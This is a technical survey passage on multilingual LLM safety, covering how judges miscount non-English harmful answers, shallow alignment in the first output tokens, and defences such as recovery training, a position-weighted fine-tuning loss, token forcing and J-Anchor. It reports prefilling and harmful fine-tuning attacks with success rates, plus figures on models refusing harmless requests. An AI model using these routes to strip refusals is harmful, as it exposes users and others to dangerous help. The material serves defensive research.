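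A classifier that looks for harmful answers instead of refusals can miss harmful answers that aren't in English. Under the HarmBench criteria, the output of a successful attack "must be in English, or otherwise easy for English-speakers to identify" as an instance of the harmful behaviour. A working keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types, still counts if its comments are in another language. The developers gave these criteria to the people who labelled replies and included them in the classifier's prompt.

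The HarmBench rule is reasonable for an English benchmark, but in other languages it can leave harmful answers uncounted. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in Yoruba, refuses 40 and answers 60 with harmful instructions, all in Yoruba prose. The true attack success rate is 60%. A judge that followed the rule literally would report 0%, while using the English keyword list would give 100% because it would miss the Yoruba refusals.

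If the model wrote the same 60 answers in English, the HarmBench figure would rise to 60%. Training a model to reply in the user's language could therefore make it look safer, even if it gave as much harmful help as before.

Only testing would show how strictly the HarmBench classifier applies the rule in practice. Its 93.2% agreement with people doesn't show this, because those people were following the same rule. Yang and colleagues still used this classifier in 2026 to measure attack success. It suits their English requests, but anyone repeating their experiment in Yoruba would need to translate the replies first or use a different judge.

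### Replies that neither refuse nor help

Models that are weak in a language sometimes give replies that are off-topic or make no sense. Such a reply is not a refusal, but it doesn't help anyone do harm. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses GPT-4o to label each reply as safe, unsafe or invalid. In that study, fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on refusals written by another model lowered its share of safe replies, mainly because more replies were invalid.

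A judge with only two labels must assign one of them to a garbled reply. Aziz and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to count such a reply as a non-refusal unless it clearly refuses. An attack success rate that includes only harmful answers counts the same reply as a failed attack. A model that often writes garbled Swahili can therefore appear both unlikely to refuse and hard to attack.

HarmBench tested keyword matching on harmful requests paired with unrelated, harmless text. Keyword matching classified only 28.2% of the pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for HarmBench's own classifier. The unrelated text usually contained no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counted it as a successful attack.

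A separate label for invalid replies keeps them out of the wrong category, but judges also disagree about which replies are invalid. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 label the same 3,150 replies from Llama-3-8B in ten languages. The two judges differed by 3.4 percentage points on the share of invalid replies and by 1.9 points on the share of unsafe ones.

*HealMed* (2026), which tests models on medical questions in nine languages, counts a response as a refusal only if the model explicitly declines and gives no substantive information. By this definition, GPT-4o refused 2% of the questions in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, but none in English.

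Incoherence can also make a change to a model look like a safety improvement. Hawkins and colleagues found that compliance with harmful requests often fell to zero after five passes through their fine-tuning data, which they attribute to a collapse in the models' abilities. Testing the model on harmless requests in the same language can reveal such a collapse, because a broken model won't answer those either.

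Aziz and colleagues' main measure subtracts the refusal rate for harmless requests from the rate for harmful ones. For Qwen2.5 in English, the difference was 89.1 points. In Yoruba, the model refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, a difference of 3.7 points. Some of those refusals may be errors by GPT-4o-mini, but the 43.5% refusal rate alone would have suggested far more protection than the model gave.

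## Safety that rests on the first few output tokens

In June 2024, Qi and colleagues called a model's safety alignment "shallow" if training changed its output probabilities mainly at the first few tokens of the reply, which is enough to start a refusal. Several attacks had already exploited this weakness. Qi and colleagues studied Meta's Llama 2 and Google's first Gemma, which are now old, but researchers in 2026 still compare new defences with the two they proposed. One of those two remains the clearest case of a method anchored to token positions.

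The main test set, HEx-PHI, contains 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful, so the figures leave out partly harmful replies. All the tests were in English.

### Refusal openings in a model without safety training

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues tested how much these openings matter by prefilling a refusal opening in every reply from the base versions of both models, which have had no safety training. The table gives the share of harmful replies.

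| Prefilled opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Ordinary text contains many refusals, so a base model has already learned how they usually continue. Safety training can therefore produce refusals by making only their opening words likely, since the model can complete the rest without further training.

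Prefilling only "I apologize" left about 14% of replies harmful in both models, presumably because an answer can still follow an apology. Adding "but I cannot" removed nearly all of these harmful replies. If openings work the same way in Korean and Japanese, where the negation comes last, a prefilled apology would stop most harmful replies, but an opening long enough to include the negation would stop more. The shortcut also depends on the base model having seen plenty of refusals in the language, which is doubtful for Yoruba.

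The next experiment located the positions at which safety training had changed the models. Qi and colleagues gave the aligned model and its base version the same harmful answers, one token at a time, and compared their predictions for the next token with a measure called KL divergence:

D = Σ_i p(i) · log( p(i) / q(i) )

Here p(i) is the probability the aligned model gives token i, and q(i) is the base model's. If the two models agree, D is zero. Suppose the only possible tokens were "I" and "Sure", and the aligned model gave them 90% and 10% while the base model gave them 10% and 90%. Then D would be about 1.76.

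In both model families, the divergence between the aligned and base models was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would. Prefilling confirmed this. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful output in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given the first forty.

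Later models have the same weakness. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) prefilled 5 to 25 tokens of an agreeing reply in five models, including versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, and the attacks succeeded 49.6% of the time on average. The paper's own training method, which does not use prefilled examples, lowered this to 21.7%.

### Why safety training changes so little after the opening

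Qi and colleagues attribute this reliance on the first few tokens to how models are trained. People who write example replies for training have no reason to write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for replies it wrote itself. Once it starts every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it isn't penalized for what it would have written next.

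*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more mathematical explanation. The training loss for a single token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The slope of this loss with respect to that token's score is p − 1, so training on a token that the model already predicts well hardly changes the model. In an invented example, if the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.05 at the start of a reply, training pushes the score of "I" upwards with a strength of 0.95. If the model gives "request" a probability of 0.95 after "I cannot fulfill your", the push is only 0.05. Lyu and colleagues measured these probabilities in the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions. For both refusals and harmful answers, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first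 few positions and then stayed high.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes the reliance on early tokens to the structure of the loss. Every later token is conditioned on the early ones, so the parameters that affect early tokens receive a training signal from many positions, while the signal from later tokens is diluted.

These explanations lead to different predictions for a low-resource language such as Yoruba. If predictability is the cause, a base model that has seen few Yoruba refusals would find their later tokens hard to predict, so training on such refusals would change more of the reply. If the structure of the loss is the cause, safety training should be shallow in any language. Measuring the divergence at each position of Yoruba replies could help decide between them, but nobody appears to have published such a measurement.

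### Training the model to turn back

The first remedy of Qi and colleagues is to train on the examples that people would not write. Each one combines a harmful instruction x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The model sees the instruction followed by the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to continue with the refusal, even though the switch happens in the middle of a sentence. The loss adds a second term to preserve the model's usefulness:

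loss = 0.2 · [−log P(r | x, h_1, …, h_k)] + 0.8 · [−log P(y′ | x′)]

The first term is small when the model gives the refusal a high probability despite the harmful opening. In half the cases k is zero, which makes the example an ordinary refusal, and in the other half k is a random number from 1 to 100. In the second term, x′ is a harmless instruction and y′ is the answer the model gave before this training, so minimizing this term trains the model to keep answering harmless instructions as it did.

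Qi and colleagues applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat with only 256 harmful instructions. The success rate of five-token prefilling fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. They also varied the maximum length of the harmful openings in training. The table shows how often prefilling succeeded for each maximum.

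| Longest opening in training | 5 tokens prefilled | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 160 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 42.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

The protection extends somewhat beyond the opening lengths used in training and then weakens. A model trained on openings of up to five tokens was nearly safe against five-token openings but not against twenty-token ones.

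Recovery training helped less against attacks that don't fix the start of the reply. It reduced the success rate of attacks that add an automatically optimised string to the request from 36.5% to 18.4% on HEx-PHI. The model also remained unsafe to fine-tune. After further training on 100 harmful examples, the recovery-trained model gave harmful replies 55.2% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the original.

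### A loss that holds the first five tokens in place

The second remedy is for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. Such fine-tuning can quickly undo safety training. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates and 87.9% after six. The model's output probabilities changed most at the first few tokens. An aligned model gives the opening of a harmful answer a very low probability, so the loss there is large and produces a large update.

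Harmless data can cause a milder version of this effect. Llama-2-7B-Chat had learned to open helpful replies with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in a dataset of database queries start directly with the query. Qi and colleagues suspect that this mismatch causes large updates to the first tokens, which also disturb the openings of refusals. On this dataset, harmful replies rose to 13.6% within ten updates and reached only 14.9% after more than 600.

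Their solution is to limit how far fine-tuning can move the early tokens. For the token at position t of a training reply, let R_t be the probability that the model now gives it, divided by the probability that the original aligned model gave it. The loss is

loss = − Σ_t (2/β_t) · log σ(β_t · log R_t), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Its parts work as follows:

- **log R_t** measures how far the model has moved from the original at this position. It is zero at the start of fine-tuning and grows as the model learns the training token.
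- **σ**, the sigmoid function, levels off towards 1 as its input grows, so raising the token's probability further brings less and less reward.
- **β_t** sets how soon this levelling off happens at position t. A larger value means a stricter limit.
- **2/β_t** rescales the result so that the first update is the same size as in ordinary fine-tuning, whatever the value of β_t.

The effect is easiest to see in the size of the updates. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the loss multiplies the update from position t by a weight:

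w_t = 2 / (1 + R_t^β_t)

Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for tokens two to five, and 0.1 for all later tokens. The weights are then:

| Change in the token's probability | β = 0.5 (token 1) | β = 2 (tokens 2–5) | β = 0.1 (later tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 times higher | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 100 times higher | 0.18 | 0.0002 | 0.77 |

Once the probability of a token at positions two to five has risen tenfold, the training example has almost no further influence on that token. The limit is looser for the first token, whose weight falls to 0.02 only after its probability has risen about ten thousand times. The model learns later tokens almost as it would without the limit. If a token becomes less probable than it was in the original model, its weight rises above 1 and training raises its probability again.

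With this loss, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples was 4.6% instead of 88.9% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 1.9% instead of 81.6% for Gemma. The models still gained most of the benefit of fine-tuning on harmless datasets. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama reached 37.4% accuracy, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

This result depends on concentrating the constraint on early tokens. With β at 0.1 everywhere, the attack success rate was 86.2%. With β at 2 everywhere, it fell to 0.5%, but accuracy on GSM8K dropped to 2.1%. All weights equal 1 before the model has changed, so the first update is unconstrained and could already damage the refusals. Qi and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates. Without this step, the attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning was 29.1% instead of 4.6%.

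The loss did much worse in an independent test on newer models. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared the loss with their own method, PACT. They fine-tuned four models on 4,500 GSM8K problems mixed with 500 harmful examples, then measured attack success on HarmBench.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Position-weighted loss | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% |
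| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 77.0% | 34.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.0% | 42.5% | 14.5% |

The result depends on the benchmark. On StrongREJECT, another benchmark, the same loss cut Qwen's rate from 71.3% to 10.9%. But fine-tuning on the mathematics problems did not improve its accuracy, which was 56.6% before and 56.0% after.

The amount of training may explain part of the gap between the two papers. Based on their reported settings, Wang, Shi and colleagues made about 7,500 small updates, while the original experiment made at most 50. A limit that slows the drift at each position may not hold over that many updates. Tokenizers are a less likely cause, since by Serval's counts most current ones split English text into nearly the same number of tokens.

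### Five tokens in another language

The position-weighted loss can be applied to any language, but it acts only on the requests and replies in the fine-tuning data. If a customer's data are in English, the loss limits changes to the openings of English replies but does not directly limit changes to Yoruba replies. Fine-tuning on English can still weaken refusals in Yoruba because all languages share the model's parameters. The loss may protect those refusals indirectly by shrinking the largest updates, but it would not correct the model if the Yoruba openings drifted anyway.

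If the customer's data are in Yoruba, the limit does apply to Yoruba replies, but it holds the model close to its original behaviour, whether or not that behaviour was safe. A loss that perfectly preserved the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B would also preserve its 82.9% compliance rate in Yoruba.

A five-token window also covers less text in languages that need more tokens than English. If a language needs 2.5 times as many, which is close to the ratio for Hindi on Llama 3's tokenizer, five tokens hold only as much text as two tokens of English. The window would cover all of the refusal "I cannot help with that" in English, but only roughly the equivalent of "I cannot" in this language. The same applies to harmful fine-tuning data, where the replies are answers instead of refusals. The window would cover the equivalent of "Sure" and the comma instead of "Sure, here is how".

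The remaining seven or eight tokens of the opening fall under the looser limit. Once a token's probability has risen tenfold, its weight is 0.89 under this limit instead of 0.02, so the data can have about 45 times as much influence at those positions as at the equivalent English ones.

How much this matters depends on how early a reply commits to refusing or answering. The prefilling experiment gives a rough idea for English. Starting the Llama base model's replies with "I cannot" left 16.4% of them harmful, and starting with "I cannot fulfill" left 5.4%. Two English tokens therefore largely determine the outcome. In a language that puts negation last, the same amount of text would probably determine less. If the tokenizer splits the first word into fragments that could begin either a refusal or an answer, the first token or two may have no effect on the outcome.

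A developer could lengthen the strict window to 13 tokens for this language. That would restore coverage but also restrict more of each reply, which could matter for tasks with short answers. A dataset that mixes languages would need a different window for each one.

Recovery training has a larger margin because it uses openings of up to 100 tokens, equivalent to 40 English tokens at a ratio of 2.5. A harmful opening that takes 20 tokens in English would take 50 in the other language, still within the training range. If the maximum had been 25 tokens, this opening would have far exceeded it. In English, attacks on the version trained with that maximum succeeded 6.4% of the time at 20 tokens and 15.2% at 40, so one could expect a rate of at least 15% in the other language. This estimate assumes that protection depends on the number of tokens and not on how much harmful content they express,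 and the English experiments can't separate the two.

For recovery training, the language of the examples is probably a greater concern than their length. The model was trained to turn from English answers to English refusals. To do the same in Hindi, it would have to recover from harmful text it had never seen in training, then refuse in Hindi or switch to English.

### The closest multilingual test

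Nobody appears to have published a test of either remedy in a language other than English. The nearest evidence comes from *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024), which studies DeRTa, a close relative of recovery training. DeRTa teaches a model to break off a harmful reply at any point and refuse, using the word "sorry" to mark the switch. The researchers worried that a method relying on an English word might fail in other languages, so they tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in five languages. They report that it remained safe across them, although the training data contained only English.

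This is encouraging for recovery training because it suggests a model can learn in English to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful response, and then do so in other languages. But the result comes from one large model, which probably handles those languages better than a 7-billion-parameter model would. The attack success rate also doesn't show whether the model refused in the user's language, refused in English or wrote something useless. The result provides very little evidence about the position-weighted loss, since DeRTa teaches a new behaviour and the loss only protects an existing one.

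The loss would not be difficult to test directly. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on harmful English examples with the loss and another without it, then compare how often each complies with harmful requests in languages where the model reliably refused before fine-tuning.

### Deeper training and other anchors

Some newer methods try to make safety less dependent on the first few tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a model on preferences in stages and measures how strongly it suppresses each token of an unsafe reply. Average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method for models that reason before they answer, reports that divergence from the base model stays high well beyond the first tokens. However, Qi and colleagues caution that divergence shows only that two models differ,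 not that one is safer.

Safety methods that change the model's behavior deep into the reply should be less sensitive to how finely a tokenizer splits the text. If a language needs 2.5 times as many tokens as English, position 100 still corresponds to position 40 in English. But Lyu and colleagues argue that depth is not enough, because harmful text in the middle of a reply can redirect the model even after a long refusal. They propose training the model to recover from any position.

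*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead keeps the safety decision at the start of the output. The model first writes an assessment of the request and an explicit decision, and this decision, rather than a refusal phrase, determines what follows. Overwriting the decision makes the reply safer or less safe, depending on the new decision. Because the decision is a fixed field, the method doesn't depend on how refusals begin in Korean, but the model must still recognise a harmful request in Korean to decide correctly.

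A reasoning model's first output tokens are part of its reasoning, not the reply that the user reads. *First Token Matters* (2026) tests English openings for this reasoning that range from one token ("Safety") to eight ("Let's think about safety first."). In a language that needs 2.5 times as many tokens as English, the longest opening would take about 20 tokens. But if a model reasons in English regardless of the user's language, the opening would not need to be translated.

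Defences can also depend on a particular English word without their developers intending it. The researchers behind *GradShield* (2026), a method that filters harmful examples out of fine-tuning data, checked for this by making every harmful answer begin with "I can help with this", so that it shared its first word with a typical refusal. The filter still worked, with an attack success rate of 7% after fine-tuning, compared with 100% without a defence. A similar check in another language would need an opening that refusals and answers share in that language.

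PACT, which did best in the retest, uses 50 "safety tokens" instead of the five positions and keeps their probabilities close to the original model's throughout the reply. To find them, Wang, Shi and colleagues looked for the tokens that an aligned Qwen2.5 model favours more than its base version when it refuses harmful questions. The top ten are "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant".

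Much of PACT's success, though, comes from how it sets its reference probabilities. In one series of tests, applying the limit only to the safety tokens instead of the whole vocabulary lowered attack success on HarmBench only from 73.0% to 69.0%, and giving more weight to the most important tokens lowered it to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from changing the reference probabilities. PACT bases them partly on what the original model would predict without seeing the request, which makes them less sensitive to harmful training examples.

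That change involves no English words, but it still acts through the list of safety tokens. To protect Yoruba refusals, a developer could build a new list from them, much as *J-Anchor* needs a new list for each model. Llama-3.1-8B would provide little material for that list, because it refused so few harmful Yoruba requests and probably wrote some of those refusals in English.

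## Methods that look for or favour refusal words while the model writes

Recovery training and the position-weighted loss change a model's parameters, but a developer can also leave the parameters alone and intervene while the model writes. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the forerunner of these methods, fine-tuned a copy of a model on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests. For the first two tokens of every reply, the method then moved the original model's probabilities towards the copy's, which made openings such as "I" and "Sorry" more likely when the request was harmful. Three later methods need no retrained copy because they work with refusal tokens directly.

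### Forcing one token

Gu and colleagues control only the first token. They give the model 36 harmful requests and collect two replies to each, with GPT-4 checking that every reply is a refusal. If one isn't, the model tries again. The 72 refusals then give a probability for each first token y:

P_safety(y) = (number of refusals that begin with y) / 72

For Llama-2-7B-Chat, this distribution is 87.5% "I", 8.3% "As" and 4.2% "It". For Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, it is 100% "I". The software draws the first token of every reply from this distribution, whatever the request, and the model writes the rest as usual.

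Averaged over eight kinds of attack, the attack success rate fell from 50.8% to 15.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 11.0% to 1.0% for Llama 2. These rates are based on an English keyword list, but GPT-4's harmfulness ratings also fell, from 2.86 to 1.60 out of 5 for Qwen.

Part of the benefit comes from replacing the compliant opening that an attacker wants. Gu and colleagues measured this by forcing the neutral word "Hi" instead of the usual trigger tokens. In one test of Vicuna-7B, an older chat model, the attack success rate was 88% without a defence, 46% with "Hi" and 6% with the trigger tokens. On Llama 2, "Hi" made no difference, while the trigger tokens lowered the rate from 18% to zero.

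Forcing more tokens reduced usefulness much more than it improved safety. On Llama 2, the usefulness of replies to ordinary requests fell by about 1.5% with one forced token, 11.1% with two and 23.5% with four. The second token did not improve safety, and four tokens improved the harmfulness score by only about 3%. A model forced to start with "I" can still write "I'm glad you asked!", but one forced to start with "I cannot fulfill" is unlikely to give a helpful answer.

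Even one token has drawbacks. Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate on harmless requests in one test set rose from 12.0% to 20.8%. Qwen's success rate on programming tasks fell from 72.0% to 63.4%, even though the researchers removed the forced opening sentence from its answers.

The method depends on the most common first token of an English refusal also being a natural way to begin an answer. Qwen and Gemma usually begin Korean refusals with 죄, the first syllable of "I'm sorry". Forcing that syllable would make the model begin every response with an apology, so forcing one token in Korean might reduce usefulness as much as forcing two or more does in English. Llama usually begins Korean refusals with 저 ("I"), which would reduce usefulness less but would also push the model less strongly towards refusing.

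A developer could instead keep the English "I" for every language. The model would then probably continue in English, in which it is well trained to refuse, but a Korean speaker who asked a harmless question would also get an answer in English.

### Raising and lowering the scores of refusal words

*Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers models that take an image along with text. The image can determine whether a question is safe to answer. For example, "How do I run faster?" is harmless with a picture of a park but worrying with a picture of a cliff edge.

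Their method, SafeCoDe, has three steps:

1. The software runs the model on the real image and on a copy blurred with random noise. It subtracts 0.3 times the second set of token scores from the first, which favours tokens that depend on what the image shows.
2. A separate model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, looks at the question and the image and returns a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe".
3. For the first five tokens of the reply, the software adds 1 to the score of every refusal token if the verdict is "unsafe" and subtracts 1 if it is "safe".

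Adding 1 to a token's score multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.7. If "Sorry" had a probability of 30%, this would raise it to about 54%. Adjusting the score is gentler than forcing a token, and it can also discourage needless refusals.

Liu and colleagues tested the steps separately on Qwen3-VL-32B. The first column below gives the share of situations, safe and unsafe, that the model handled correctly on one benchmark. The second gives the share of harmless requests it refused on another benchmark.

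| Version | Correct decisions | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.4% | 23.7% |
| Image contrast only | 56.9% | 6.7% |
| Verdict and refusal words only | 57.6% | 10.7% |
| Full method | 65.0% | 6.3% |

The image contrast uses no word list, so it could work in any language. The verdict could also help, since the answering model no longer has to recognise the danger by itself. But the verdict acts only through the refusal words, which come from a list of 17 English phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I am not allowed to".

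If the model were about to reply in Korean and gave "Sorry" a probability of 0.1%, the adjustment would raise it to only 0.27%. A "safe" verdict would be equally ineffective, because lowering the scores of English words would not prevent a needless refusal in Korean.

Adding Korean tokens to the list would be harder if the tokenizer splits the words, because the software boosts every token on the list at each of the first five positions, regardless of order. A fragment such as 죄, which also means "crime", would help at the start of an apology but could disrupt the sentence at the third or fourth position.

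### How J-Anchor turns words into directions

J-Anchor works on the model's activations instead of its output scores. Yang and colleagues found that when an attacker prefills the reply with a harmful opening, the model's internal refusal signal fades faster than its harmfulness signal. By the end of the prefilled text, the refusal signal has dropped to the level of a harmless request, while the harmfulness signal is still higher than it would be for a harmless request. J-Anchor measures both signals just before the reply begins and uses these measurements to restore the refusal signal later.

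To define the signals, it needs a link between words and activations. Each layer of a model represents each position in the text as a long list of numbers, h. In the last layer, the model computes the score of token i by multiplying these numbers by a vector w_i that belongs to that token. Earlier layers have no such direct link to words. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, supplies one. It uses a matrix J that records how much the numbers in the last layer change, on average, when those in an earlier layer change. Every vocabulary token then has a direction in the earlier layer:

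d_i = Jᵀ (w_i − w̄)

Here w̄ is the average vector across the whole vocabulary, and subtracting it removes what all tokens have in common. Moving the activations along d_i tends to make the model more likely to write token i, immediately or later in the text. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), which uses the same lens, likewise treats each direction as the model's tendency to write one token.

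A list of 20 refusal tokens gives 20 directions, many of them nearly parallel, since "sorry" and "Sorry" mean the same thing. J-Anchor condenses them with a singular value decomposition, a standard technique that finds a set of perpendicular axes and ranks them by how much of the original directions they account for. If σ_1, σ_2 and so on measure the strength of the axes, the share covered by the first r of them is

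(σ_1² + … + σ_r²) / (sum of all σ²)

J-Anchor keeps the smallest number of axes that accounts for at least 90% of the total squared strength. For example, if three axes had strengths of 3, 1 and 0.5, the first would account for 88% and the first two for 98%, so J-Anchor would keep two. The kept axes span the refusal subspace. For harmfulness, J-Anchor keeps only the strongest axis.

This procedure favours whichever language has the most words on the list. Suppose a developer added one Korean token to 20 English ones of equal strength, and the Korean token's direction was perpendicular to all of theirs. It would account for less than 5% of the total, so the 90% rule could discard it. If the Korean direction were instead nearly parallel to the English ones, discarding it would not matter.

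### The single-token rule

The refusal list has eight English entries, including "sorry", "unable" and "decline", and seven Chinese ones, including 抱歉 ("sorry") and 无法 ("unable to"). Yang and colleagues try each entry in four forms, capitalized or not and with or without a leading space. They keep a form only if the model's tokenizer encodes it as exactly one token.

The rule follows from the lens having one direction per vocabulary entry. A word that the tokenizer splits into three pieces has a direction for each piece but none for the whole word. If the 죄 that begins Korean refusals in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 is the start of the apology 죄송합니다, that word takes at least two tokens in both models and does not satisfy the rule. A language whose refusal words all fail contributes nothing to the refusal subspace, even if a developer has listed them. J-Anchor would still run on requests in that language,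 but only with directions from English and Chinese words.

Using the direction of the first piece, 죄, would be risky because a harmless question about criminal law might then look like the start of a refusal.

English has the same difficulty on a small scale, and the researchers make exceptions for it. Tokenizers often split "can't", so the researchers add its last token. That token may be just "'t", which also ends "don't" and "isn't". They also include every vocabulary token that begins with "apolog". They make no similar exceptions for Chinese refusal words. The four forms also help little with Chinese, which has no capital letters and doesn't normally put spaces between words.

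Besides English and Chinese words, the harmfulness list contains two Russian stems, запрещ ("forbid") and опасн ("danger"). A vocabulary token matches if it begins with one of these stems, which accommodates the many endings of Russian words. But if a tokenizer splits a word before the end of the stem, no token matches. Since the refusal list has no Russian entries, J-Anchor might detect danger through Russian words but could then restore refusal only through English and Chinese ones.

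### Restoring the refusal signal

J-Anchor scores each axis by how closely the activations point along it, compared with 500 harmless requests:

z = (c − μ) / s

Here c is the cosine of the angle between the activations and the axis, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of c for the harmless requests. A score of zero is therefore typical of a harmless request. The method then proceeds as follows:

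1. **Deciding whether to act.** At the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, J-Anchor takes the higher of the main refusal score and the harmfulness score, and averages the result over three layers. If the average is 0.75 or less, it leaves the reply alone.
2. **Setting a target.** For each refusal axis, the target is ρ times the higher of two starting scores, that axis's own and the harmfulness score. The strength ρ is 2 or 3, depending on the model.
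3. **Correcting the prefilled text.** Wherever an axis scores below its target, J-Anchor moves the activations along the axis to make up the difference.
4. **Watching the reply.** While the model writes, J-Anchor corrects an axis only when its score falls below its starting value.

Suppose a request starts with a refusal score of 1.5 and a harmfulness score of 2, and ρ is 3. The target is then 6. If the refusal score drops to 0.5 during the prefilled text, J-Anchor adds a correction of 5.5 standard deviations. Once the model is writing freely, a refusal score of 3 would trigger no correction because it is above 1.5.

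Because the harmfulness score sets a minimum for the target, J-Anchor could in principle strengthen refusal in a language where the model recognises harm but seldom refuses. This would work only if harmful requests in that language register on an axis built mainly from English words. The zero point could also be wrong for that language, because the 500 harmless requests come from an English dataset. If Korean text scored 0.5 on the harmfulness axis just for being Korean, ordinary Korean requests would start much closer to the threshold of 0.75.

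### How well J-Anchor works, and how much depends on the words

On English benchmarks, J-Anchor stops nearly all prefilling attacks. The table gives attack success rates on StrongREJECT when the response is prefilled with a short agreeing opening and with 500 tokens of a harmful answer, followed by refusal rates for harmless XSTest requests. Each cell shows the rate without and with J-Anchor.

| Model | Short opening | 500 tokens | Harmless requests refused |
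|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% → 1.0% | 90.4% → 0.3% | 7.6% → 7.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% → 0.0% | 92.3% → 0.0% | 12.0% → 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% → 0.3% | 91.7% → 0.0% | 6.0% → 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7% → 3.8% | 90.7% → 11.5% | 4.0% → 5.6% |

Some competing defences reinsert the assistant header to make the model reconsider. They stopped about as many attacks but usually made the model refuse many more harmless requests. The results in the table are good evidence that the method transfers across tokenizers in English if the developer rebuilds the token list and adjusts ρ for each model.

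Yang and colleagues also replaced the refusal directions with others. These are the attack success rates with 500 prefilled tokens:

| Directions used | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.5% | 0.3% | 59.1% | 53.0% |
| Same words, without the Jacobian | 79.9% | 2.6% | 31.9% | 13.7% |
| Harmful minus harmless requests | 4.5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 17.9% |
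| J-Anchor | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.5% |

On Gemma, random directions worked almost as well as the chosen ones, so the Gemma result is weak evidence about the word list. The attack success rate doesn't show whether those replies were refusals or nonsense. On the other three models, the choice of direction clearly mattered.

The version in the third row is the most useful for other languages because it uses no words. Its direction is the difference between the model's average activations for harmful and for harmless requests. It came fairly close to J-Anchor on every model, although the researchers tuned its settings separately. A developer could calculate such a direction from Korean requests without having to find any one-token Korean words.

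Aziz and colleagues similarly prepared two related steering methods for low-resource languages. One version learned its directions from ten high-resource languages, and another added 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language. This avoids the single-token rule but still requires the model to represent harmful and harmless requests differently in that language.

### Collecting refusal tokens from replies

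Liu and colleagues acknowledge that refusal openings vary between models and languages, and that they designed their list for English. They propose that developers collect a small sample of refusals, extract the most frequent openings and keep those that predict a refusal. They didn't try this, but it seems feasible, since Wang and colleagues used a similar procedure to find first refusal tokens in fourteen languages.

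The developer needs a judge that can recognise refusals in the language, and replies to harmless requests for comparison. Without those replies, the procedure would select any common opening, even if it doesn't signal a refusal. The developer also has to repeat the procedure for every tokenizer. Above all, the model has to refuse often enough to provide examples.

Llama-3.1-8B refused only about 17% of the harmful Yoruba requests. Gu and colleagues used 72 refusals, but a sample of 72 replies would contain only about 12 refusals in Yoruba, compared with about 71 in English. Generating about 420 Yoruba replies should yield 72 refusals and takes little compute.

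Collecting more replies would not make the examples better. The human audit by Aziz and colleagues found that more than a fifth of the replies in low-resource languages that GPT-4o-mini had labelled as refusals were not refusals. The real refusals may also be in English, as some of Llama's refusals of Yoruba requests probably were, so collecting more of them might only add more English words to the list.

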